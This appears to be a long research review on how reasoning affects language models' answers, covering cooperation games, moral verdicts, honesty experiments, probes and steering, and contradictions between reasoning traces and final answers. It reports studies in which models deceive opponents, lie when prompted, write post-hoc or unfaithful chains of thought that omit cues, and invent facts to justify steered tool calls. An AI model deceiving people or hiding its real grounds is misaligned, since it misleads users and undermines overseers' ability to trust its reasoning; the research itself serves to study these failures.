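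Li and Shirado suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to give prosocial answers, while reasoning techniques descend partly from programs built to beat people at games such as poker. This explanation resembles the two-modes reading. The first half is plausible for GPT-4o, but the second is harder to apply, because they class GPT-4o as a model without explicit reasoning capabilities and a change of prompt was enough to reduce its cooperation. Direct answers are also not always generous. DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, gave its points away in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

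### Free-riding by reasoning models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, made the game longer and let players punish each other. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and contributes any number of them to its group's pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before being split equally. A player who contributes c tokens in a group of N therefore ends this stage with

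20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N.

In a group of seven, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it. If everyone contributes 20, each player ends with 32. If one player contributes nothing, that player ends with about 47 and the other six with about 27.

Before contributing, players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a player can spend one token to add one token to another player's payoff or remove three from it.

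The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most. o1-mini averaged 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. One of o1-mini's justifications was that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff" in a group without sanctions.

These comparisons are between models, and the prompt asked every model to justify its decisions. The ordinary models therefore weren't simply giving direct answers.

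In the closest thing to a same-model comparison, however, o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run. The model's earnings fell at the same time, to 37 tokens per round at high effort. This is less than the 40 tokens that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues calculate for universal free-riding, which include an extra 20 for sanctions.

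### Repeated games with a stated goal

Li and Shirado's prompts did not specify a goal, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told models to maximise their long-term rewards. Copies of the same model played up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance after each round that the game would continue. The researchers varied how many past rounds appeared in the prompt, and compared models that wrote a chain of thought with the same models giving only a decision.

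In a two-player trust game with 80 past rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. This is the largest gap because the comparison uses the game on which each model performed worst. In the other three games, Llama cooperated in every round while reasoning.

The reasoning seems to respond to the strategic situation. With reasoning, Llama contributed to a public goods game 2.9% of the time when the prompt showed no earlier rounds and 100% of the time when it showed one. Withholding makes more sense without a record of earlier rounds, because a player can't reward or punish others for what they did.

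The collapse of cooperation in the trust game is harder to defend as good calculation, because the stated goal was long-term reward and a group of identical players earns less when it stops cooperating. Gemma 3 12B's reward fell from 8.6 to 5.2 as the visible history grew and its cooperation declined.

The researchers then replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, although the prompt still showed 80 rounds. The content of the history evidently caused much of the decline. Chains of thought often listed past defections at length, which would give the model more text in favour of retaliating.

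Liu, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. In the trust game, which was absent from the training data, the rate rose from 35% to 100%. This suggests that the style of reasoning affects the choice, but 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

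### Games in which cooperation pays

A game in which cooperating always gives a player a higher payoff than defecting can separate generosity from calculation, because even a selfish player who understands the rules should cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included such a "harmony game". Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in it only about 60% of the time. In one justification, GPT-4o described defecting again as safer because both players had defected in the previous round, although defecting always gave a lower payoff. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time.

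The newer models evidently handled the payoffs better, but they differ from the older ones in far more than reasoning. They still did better than the older models when the researchers reduced their thinking, so some of the improvement probably came from training.

The same researchers had the models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In the last round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Against partners who followed a generous strategy, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. The models understood the payoffs but still chose differently, possibly because they had different preferences or understood the task differently.

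Other results make it unlikely that reasoning generally makes models more selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found DeepSeek R1 more cooperative than V3 across a range of games, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. Turning on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time in an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but six switched to full cooperation once the similarity score reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. Higher reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to a formal model of the payoffs. Here, reasoning seems to make choices depend more closely on the payoffs, which can favour cooperation or defection.

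### Moral verdicts

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, in which saving several people means letting a trolley kill one. Each model answered in an instant and a thinking setting with the same weights, though Gemini 3 Flash's thinking could only be reduced to a minimum, not turned off. The prompt asked for a verdict and then a few sentences of justification, so the instant verdicts were close to direct answers. Madur sampled each answer three times and compared the majority verdicts.

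| Model | Verdict changed | Stated ethical framework changed | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are probably noise, because even within a single setting the three verdicts differed on up to 7 scenarios and the frameworks on 4 to 22. Claude's thinking was also so short that its 1% figure is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

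The models chose a framework from a list that included utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by its outcome, and deontological ethics, which judges it by moral rules. In every model, the chosen framework changed more often than the verdict, so reasoning may have changed the models' justifications more than their conclusions. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that chains of thought about trolley problems generally rely more on rules than on outcomes, but the wording of a justification doesn't show what caused the choice.

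On the 21 scenarios where the models' instant verdicts differed, thinking raised the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur warns that this result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Selecting scenarios where the instant verdicts differed also favors chance disagreements, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat if the models had just answered again without thinking.

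### Honest and deceptive recommendations

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option. In one scenario, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The researchers measured the probability of each option immediately after the question, and again after the model had reasoned for one to 64 sentences.

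Without reasoning, the honest option was more probable about 80% of the time. Reasoning raised its probability further in the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models, and longer reasoning generally raised it more. It also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, though the amount of reasoning hardly mattered for that model. The experiment measures whether a model recommends honesty to someone else, which may differ from how honestly it reports its own actions.

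Reasoning can also be associated with more deception when deception is advantageous. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) let models send messages before playing Matching Pennies, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Reasoning versions of a Qwen and a Mistral model misrepresented their intended moves more than the ordinary versions did. The reasoning and ordinary versions are again different models, and according to the paper, the reasoning versions' extra training could explain the gap.

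*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models used the fewest reasoning tokens when told to answer truthfully. The paper suggests that they needed extra reasoning to reconcile an instruction to lie with their training in honesty. A simpler possibility is that lying takes more steps, because the model has to work out the true answer and then find a false one.

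Yuan and colleagues doubt that arguments in the reasoning fully explain their result. They cut off reasoning traces from Gemma 27B before the decision became explicit and had Gemini 3 Flash guess the recommendation from what remained. Gemini was right on about 97% of the traces that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception. The researchers call the second figure chance, but the traces were more informative than that suggests, because in a sample with equal numbers of each, about 95% of Gemini's guesses of "deceptive" would be correct. The cut also removed roughly the last fifth of the average trace, which may have contained the deciding argument.

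The researchers propose instead that honesty is the more stable state of the network, so almost any disturbance, including a stretch of reasoning, tends to push a deceptive answer back towards honesty. When they sampled new traces for the same questions, deceptive answers changed far more often than honest ones, but this would happen even without a difference in stability. Two samples from the same model are interchangeable, so changes from honest to deceptive should be as common overall as changes from deceptive to honest. If 80% of answers are honest, deceptive answers must therefore change at four times the rate of honest ones. Better evidence comes from a sample balanced between traces that moved towards honesty and traces that moved away from it. When the researchers forced an answer after every sentence in these traces, honest answers still lasted longer before changing.

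Asking a model to reason could make it favour honesty even before it had written any reasoning, so no calculation or argument in the trace can explain that part of the change. The instruction may have made the model treat the question as a serious moral one, which fits the one-policy reading, or it may have triggered a separately trained way of answering.

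## Experiments on whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, asking a model to reason could move it towards honesty before it had written any reasoning. A model may even have settled on its answer by then, in which case it writes reasoning to fit that answer, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. When this happens, the direct and reasoned answers agree because the reasoning doesn't change the answer.

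Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful to how the model reached its answer, because a model could settle on an answer at once and then write down its real grounds for it. Reasoning can also be unfaithful without being post-hoc, if the model works towards an answer step by step but leaves out something that influenced it.

### Cutting traces short and inserting mistakes

Early tests examined only the text that models wrote. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a 175-billion-parameter assistant model write 100 reasoning traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They cut off each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model to answer from what remained. On three sets of school science questions, the answer with the full trace differed from the answer with no reasoning less than 10%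 of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the two answers differed more than 60% of the time.

On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, the model's answers depended on its written reasoning more than they did on any other test except AQuA. Yet accuracy was 42% without reasoning and 43% with it, so the reasoning must have corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

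In a second test, the researchers replaced one sentence of the trace with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. In its original trace, it multiplied the two figures and chose the right answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

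If the model had chosen 7.2% before reasoning, it would probably have returned to that answer at this point. But it got only 28% of AQuA questions right without reasoning, so it may not have had a reliable early answer.

### Cues that the trace leaves out

Turpin and colleagues introduced a different test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put a misleading cue about the answer in the prompt, then checked whether the model switched to the cued answer without mentioning the cue in its reasoning. When this happens, the written reasoning omits a cause of the answer.

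In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a cue fixes the answer before the reasoning begins, using eight open models. One of their cues was a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, which the researchers had picked at random. In cases where the model switched to that option, they measured the option's probability before the reasoning and after each step.

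In the reasoning models, the cued answer was probable from the start and remained so, even when the model wrote that it had relied on the cue. In some small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the cued answer became more probable during the trace, although the model never acknowledged the cue. A trace can therefore omit the cue and still help to change the answer. Cue tests are good at detecting omissions, but they don't show when the model settled on its answer.

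### Giving the same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems without planting cues. They asked models a yes-or-no question and its reverse, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself.

One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no 198 times out of 200. In one trace, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The same reasoning implies that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model incorrectly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of these traces, it argued that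 places on different continents are too far apart for "south" to mean anything.

The full test covered 15 models and 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. The researchers called a pair unfaithful if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, the model leaned towards yes or no across similar questions, and its errors on the pair followed that lean. GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small thinking budget, was unfaithful on only two pairs.

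Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the models have a bias towards yes or no and construct reasons to fit it. Their probing experiments found part of this bias in the activations before the reasoning began. They also acknowledge that the order of the names might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and that these facts then determine its answer. In that case, the reasoning would contribute to the error rather than only justify it.

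The river example also seems to show a tendency to answer no rather than a settled answer, because Gemini did not answer no in the other 74 responses. Because the models reasoned every time, the experiment can't show whether their direct answers would have had the same bias.

### How a probe is trained and what steering adds

To look for an early answer inside the network, researchers run the model on several hundred questions and save its activations from one layer just before the reasoning starts. They then let the model finish, and label each saved list of numbers x with the answer it eventually gave. Training the probe means finding a list of weights w for which

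1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

is close to 1 when the final answer was yes and close to 0 when it was no. The researchers then test the probe on questions that they left out of the training.

Probe studies usually report AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Steering tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers subtract the average activations of the "no" cases from those of the "yes" cases to get a direction v, and then change the model's activations h as it runs:

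h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets how strongly the model is pushed, and a negative α pushes it towards "no". If the model's answers shift the way they are pushed, the direction affects them. But any large enough disturbance can disrupt a model, so researchers also need to test an unrelated direction.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to the simple decision of whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They tested two small open reasoning models on When2Call and BFCL, two benchmarks in which only some requests have a suitable tool.

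Before the model had written any reasoning, probes predicted its eventual decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for every combination of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of the four. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and was close to 1 by its end. In over 80% of cases, a probe predicted the same decision before the reasoning as it did at the end.

The researchers then steered each model on 100 requests in each direction. The table shows how many decisions flipped at the greatest steering strength. GLM-Z1-9B has no setting for turning thinking off.

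| Model and benchmark | Tool call removed, thinking on | Tool call removed, thinking off | Tool call added, thinking on | Tool call added, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%, although the lowest rate listed at this strength is 11%. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

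In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it towards a tool call, it still noted that the tool didn't match the request, but used it as if it could play the song, setting the volume to 100.

Two other models compared the traces with and without steering. Their classifications matched for 58 of the tool calls that steering added for Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered trace supported the call with invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other five, the trace mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering removed a tool call, the traces more often contained lengthy hedging or wavering than a smooth justification.

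These results show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model had decided before reasoning. The researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so the steering may have influenced each sentence of the reasoning, and the altered text may then have led to a different decision. The results for Qwen fit this explanation, since steering flipped more of its decisions with thinking on than with thinking off. If the reasoning had only justified a decision the model had already made, turning thinking on shouldn't have made the decision easier to flip.

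The high probe scores could also have a simpler cause. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, which makes the decision obvious, and in others a probe could do well by detecting how closely the request matches the tools. The main results don't compare the probes with a classifier given only the words of the prompt.

### Early answers against misleading reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combined probes and steering with text tests like Lanham's. The researchers ran five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. The tasks were spotting anachronisms (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), judging whether an action is socially acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and making simple deductions, such as the order of books on a shelf.

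For each model and task, the researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly after reasoning. They replaced that reasoning with dots or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answer changed with trace removed | Answer changed with misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
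| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronism questions, probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to give those answers. Yet every model changed its answer more than half the time when given a misleading trace. On social questions, where the probes were just as accurate, the models usually kept their early answers. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how easily an early answer can be overturned.

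The logical deduction results suggest that a low probe score is ambiguous too. Probes did worst on this task, but removing the trace rarely changed the answer. The models may have worked out the answer in their later layers, or from information the simple probe missed.

Steering the models along the probe's direction always flipped more answers than steering them along a random direction of the same length. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, but when steered, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer. In other cases, the premises stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called it implausible that they were the cheapest.

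Cox and colleagues argue that cases like the limes show that the direction influences the answer without going through the reasoning. But they added the vector at every token, including those that state the answer, and they acknowledge that the vector may just have pushed the model towards a different final word. Steering also damaged much of the reasoning. In 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered wrong answers, a judge model found both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

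Cox and colleagues ran the same tests on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Probes did much worse than on the other models, except on the anachronism task, where they scored above 0.9. But steering had almost no effect on any task, including the anachronism one. They speculate that reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model's answer depend more on its trace, though their steering method may also just work poorly on such models.

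### A decision that appears late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) compared probes with the text of the prompt. In their task, an assistant follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to speak or stay silent at a given moment. They tested Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model.

A probe on the model's activations before the reasoning began predicted its final decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added little. Probes at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and a probe at the end scored 0.976.

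Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a copy of the model to decide without reasoning, to check that a probe could find an early decision if there was one. A probe at the same position in that copy scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. The low early score in the original model is therefore unlikely to result from a general failure of the method.

The result is less clear for the middle of the trace. The probes used the activations of one token at a time, and perhaps no single token in a long trace carries the answer reliably. The score at the end may be high partly because the model has just written out its conclusion. The test used only 196 short excerpts. When Mendi and Bent used full conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond what could be predicted from the text.

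If the model would sometimes decide differently when rerun on the same conversation, no early probe could predict its decision perfectly. A probe that scored about as well as a prediction from the text alone could then mean that the model had a weak preference, which its reasoning could confirm or reverse.

This experiment also produced a large disagreement between direct and reasoned answers. When it should have stayed silent, Qwen spoke 98.9% of the time with thinking off and 23.2% with thinking on. When it should have spoken, it did so 97.4% of the time with thinking off and 42.1% with thinking on. Since the assistant should speak at about 13% of moments, at least 73% of its decisions must have changed.

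When the researchers replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% of the decisions changed. When they kept the first half of the reasoning, 27.7% changed. Nearly all of these changes were back towards the direct answer of speaking. On the two-modes reading, the filler released a response that the reasoning had been suppressing. The changes also fit the one-policy reading, because filler contains no reason to stay silent and the model would then do what it does without reasoning.

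### Easy and hard questions

The difference between these results may come partly from the questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a corrected version of MMLU and on the harder GPQA. They tried to predict the final answer from partial traces by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by asking another model whether the text so far indicated an answer. Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance on these long traces, so they used a probe that combines activations from many tokens.

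On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the second model could find a conclusion in the text. On GPQA, all three methods began close to chance and improved together as the reasoning went on. DeepSeek-R1 showed the sharpest contrast between the two tests. On MMLU, probes needed more of the trace to predict the answers of smaller models trained on R1's output. Whether a model settles on an answer early therefore depends on how hard the question is for that model.

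In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. One of these traces answered a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's prediction barely changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

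Another question was about what the command "print tuple[0]" does in Python 3. In Python 2, it prints the first item of a list, and the probe initially predicted that answer. Its confidence rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At the 38th step, the model considered how the two versions of Python differ, and both the trace and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Even a confident prediction partway through a trace can therefore reflect an answer that the model later revises.

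Steps where the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about half as common in the 215 steadily confident traces as in the others. This suggests that these steps often reflect real uncertainty, although the researchers found no consistent link between when they occurred and when the probe's prediction changed.

### What an early answer shows, and which answer wins

When a probe can read an answer early, the model could have made a guess that it goes on to test, as in the Python example. It could also have committed to an answer that the reasoning then supports, which would explain the trace about the New World Order. Or the probe could be detecting some feature of the question that usually goes with a particular answer. Cox and colleagues think that their probes mostly detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a representation of the answer.

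Early and final answers may agree simply because both are right, so their agreement doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Two unrelated methods that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them, about as often as the early and late predictions matched in the tool-call experiment.

Only cases where the early and final answers differ can provide evidence of competition, and their frequency varies widely.

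| Study and models | How researchers obtained the early answer | Final answer differed |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues, models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Forced answer before the reasoning | 65% |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | Forced answer before the reasoning | 25% |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues, reasoning models | Forced answer before the reasoning | 24% |
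| Esakkiraja and colleagues, tool calls | Probe before the reasoning | Under 20% |
| Mendi and Bent, Qwen3-8B | Same model with thinking off | At least 73% |

The 65% is less striking given that those models were very uncertain before they reasoned. A model that guessed at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time. When the reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to be correcting a mistake. In the tool-call experiment, some of the mismatches may be errors by the early probe rather than changes in the model's decision. None of these figures is adjusted for the disagreement that repeated sampling alone would produce.

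In every row, a disagreement counts only if the final answer differs from the early one, so the later answer prevails by definition. The early answer can prevail only if the reasoning supports a different answer and the model gives the early one anyway. Cox and colleagues used misleading traces to create that conflict. Across all models and tasks, the models kept their original answer in about 61% of cases and followed the trace in 39%. But GPT-5 had edited those traces, and a model that spots an error in another model's reasoning should not follow it. A single policy that weighs the question and the trace together would produce the same mixture of results.

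An answer can also change while the reasoning hardly does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares models' reasoning on the same questions under two conditions. In 71 pairs of responses (19.6%), a model gave opposite answers, but its two traces were 96% as similar as traces that led to the same answer. Something outside the reasoning may have decided these answers. However, similar traces can still differ in one decisive sentence, and GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably when its answer changed. The models reasoned in both conditions, so the role of an early answer remains unknown.

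A more direct test would use questions on which a model's direct and reasoned answers differ. Researchers would train a probe to recognise the direct answer and track its signal through the reasoning trace. If the signal faded as the model found reasons against that answer, the early answer was probably a guess. If the signal stayed strong after the reasoning reached another conclusion, that would support the two-modes reading, and steering could then test whether the signal affected the final answer. The probes in these experiments can't provide this evidence because the researchers trained them to predict the final answer.

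## Final answers that contradict the reasoning written above them

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* gives an example of a model contradicting itself. Qwen3-32B had correctly answered a multiple-choice question about where in the mouth tonsillar tissue lies, and the user replied, "Are you sure?" The model worked through the options again and ended its reasoning trace with "The answer is C," but then told the user that the correct answer was D.

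In such cases the model might have kept its early answer despite the reasoning, as the two-modes reading predicts. But contradictions are hard to count, because most traces are less explicit than this one.

### How a judge reads a trace

Researchers usually remove the final answer from a response and give the rest to a second model, the judge. The judge picks the answer that the reasoning supports, or "none" if it supports no answer, and the researchers compare this choice with the answer they removed.

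Results depend on what a study counts as a mismatch. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) uses "reasoning reversal" for cases where the reasoning clearly supports one answer and the model gives another. It has separate categories for answers that ignore a point raised in the reasoning and for reasoning too thin to have produced the answer. Only a reversal is a contradiction, but some studies count all three together.

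A judge that can solve the question may report the right answer for a trace that never reached it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) deals with a similar problem. It gives a model a student's flawed working, asks it to finish in the same way, and separately counts the cases where the model repairs the mistake and gets the right answer. The judge in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* saw only the trace and the list of valid letters, so it was less likely to supply the right answer itself.

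Checks on judges have given mixed results. *AutoRubric* (2025) reviewed 100 of its judge's decisions by hand. The judge had found over 85% of the real inconsistencies, and over 90% of those it reported were real. For *The Chain Holds*, GPT-4o reread 100 traces in which the first judge had found right reasoning followed by a wrong answer. It chose the same letter for 86, a different letter for one and no letter for 13, so some of these traces were probably less decisive than the tonsil example.

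### Italian proverbs with the ending missing

In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models the openings of 100 Italian proverbs. Each opening came with four invented endings and the option "None of the other answers", which was always correct. One invented ending was a literal synonym of the real one. An English example would be ending "Actions speak..." with "at higher volume compared to speech".

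The researchers ran each question three times and examined the full traces of two reasoning models. Qwen 3 gave 113 wrong answers out of 300. In 14 of them, the trace ended with a sentence like "The answer is X", but the model then chose a different letter. The trace's answer was correct all 14 times. DeepSeek R1 gave 87 wrong answers. Six of them contradicted the trace, and the trace's answer was correct in five of those six.

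These cases make up only 4.7% and 2% of all responses, and the analysis counted only wrong answers. It would have missed any case where the trace settled on a wrong ending but the model then correctly chose "None of the other answers". The figures therefore can't show that traces are generally more reliable than the answers that follow them.

Mensa and colleagues print only one mismatch in full, and its caption doesn't match the trace. According to the caption, the trace concludes with option C and the model selects B, both of which are wrong. The printed trace ends by choosing A, which is also wrong.

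A model's direct answer could plausibly interfere with its final answer on proverb questions, because direct answers to these questions are often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got 46% right without thinking and 73% with it. But Mensa and colleagues didn't check whether the 20 contradictory answers matched the same models' direct answers.

### Mismatches in six languages

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) examined both right and wrong answers. They collected about 66,600 responses to multiple-choice questions, mostly on history, geography and politics, from five models, and ran one of the models both with and without thinking. They told every model to think step by step. They then translated the non-English responses into English, removed the final answers and had Llama 4 Scout infer which answer each trace supported. The ranges below cover the six model settings.

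| Language | Mismatch, all answers | Mismatch when the answer was right | Mismatch when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1% | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2% | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9% | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1% | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0% | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3% | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

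Ovalle and colleagues emphasise that mismatches were about twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts. But among correct answers, every language except Korean had about the same mismatch rate as English. The higher Korean rate seems to come mainly from world history, where the judge marked 44 to 51% of correct Korean answers as unsupported by their traces in three of the settings, compared with less than 1% in English. A fault in the translated questions or responses could easily produce this concentration in one subject.

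The higher mismatch rates among wrong answers may partly reflect the judge's own knowledge. The judge had the question and the options, so it could have read the right answer into a vague trace. This would create a mismatch only when the model's final answer was wrong.

The study also counts a trace as a mismatch if it supports no single answer. In one Korean example, the model wrote that the share of the world's population in poorer countries might be 40% or 55% and that it needed more data. Its final answer went beyond its reasoning but didn't contradict it.

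In another printed example, the judge itself seems to have made the mistake. The trace contained the argument that population had grown fastest in Africa, and that Africa had seen steady economic growth, which was option D. The judge summarised the argument correctly but returned A, the option that gave Africa the lowest growth.

The researchers checked the judge against people on 24 traces, and it chose the same answer on only 15. It can't have been that unreliable on ordinary English traces. If it had misread a third of them, it would have reported mismatches in about a third of responses, but it reported them in 3% or less. Real contradictions in English are therefore probably rare, and misreadings could account for many of the reported mismatches.

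Thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's mismatch rate in five of the six languages, from 2.2% to 0.9% in English. So a long trace doesn't by itself make a model more likely to contradict its reasoning.

### When the user pushes back

*The Chain Holds* concludes instead that a separate reasoning block creates the contradiction between reasoning and answer when a user challenges the model. In its tests, the user objects eight times after the model's first answer, for instance by expressing doubt, citing experts or suggesting a wrong answer. When Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one on a set of 700 general-knowledge questions, its trace still supported the right answer in 50.7% of cases with thinking on and 12.8% with it off.

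The effect looks smaller in counts than in these percentages. With thinking on, the model switched on 67 questions, and about 34 of the switches contradicted the trace. With thinking off, it switched on 179, and about 23 of the switches did. Thinking therefore added about 11 contradictions, while it reduced the other switches from about 156 to 33. That reduction accounts for most of the difference between the percentages.

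The researchers also measured the model's probabilities for each letter immediately after the trace. In 84% of contradictory cases the right letter was the most probable, with an average probability of 0.82. The model would therefore usually have answered correctly if it had written only a letter at that point, and the error arose while it was writing its reply to the user. Ordinary sampling may explain some of these errors. If a model had a 0.82 chance of picking the right letter each time, it would have about an 80% chance of picking a wrong one at least once in eight replies.

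Making the model answer again to match its trace whenever the two disagreed made answers worse overall on the general-knowledge questions. It turned a wrong answer right in 13% of the cases where it applied and a right answer wrong in 56%. The paper attributes the harm to traces that contained the user's suggestion as well as the right answer. Whatever the cause, the stated answer must often have been right when it disagreed with the trace, and the proverb study didn't count such cases.

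### Right answers after wrong steps

In an earlier study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately created such cases. They took correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for arithmetic word problems, changed one number in a crucial step, and let the model continue from there. If the model carried the error forward, its answer would be wrong.

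The models often recovered from a mistake, either by pointing it out and correcting it or by continuing with the right number without mentioning it. In the second case, the answer no longer followed from the text. The researchers sorted the responses by hand because they couldn't get a language model to do it accurately.

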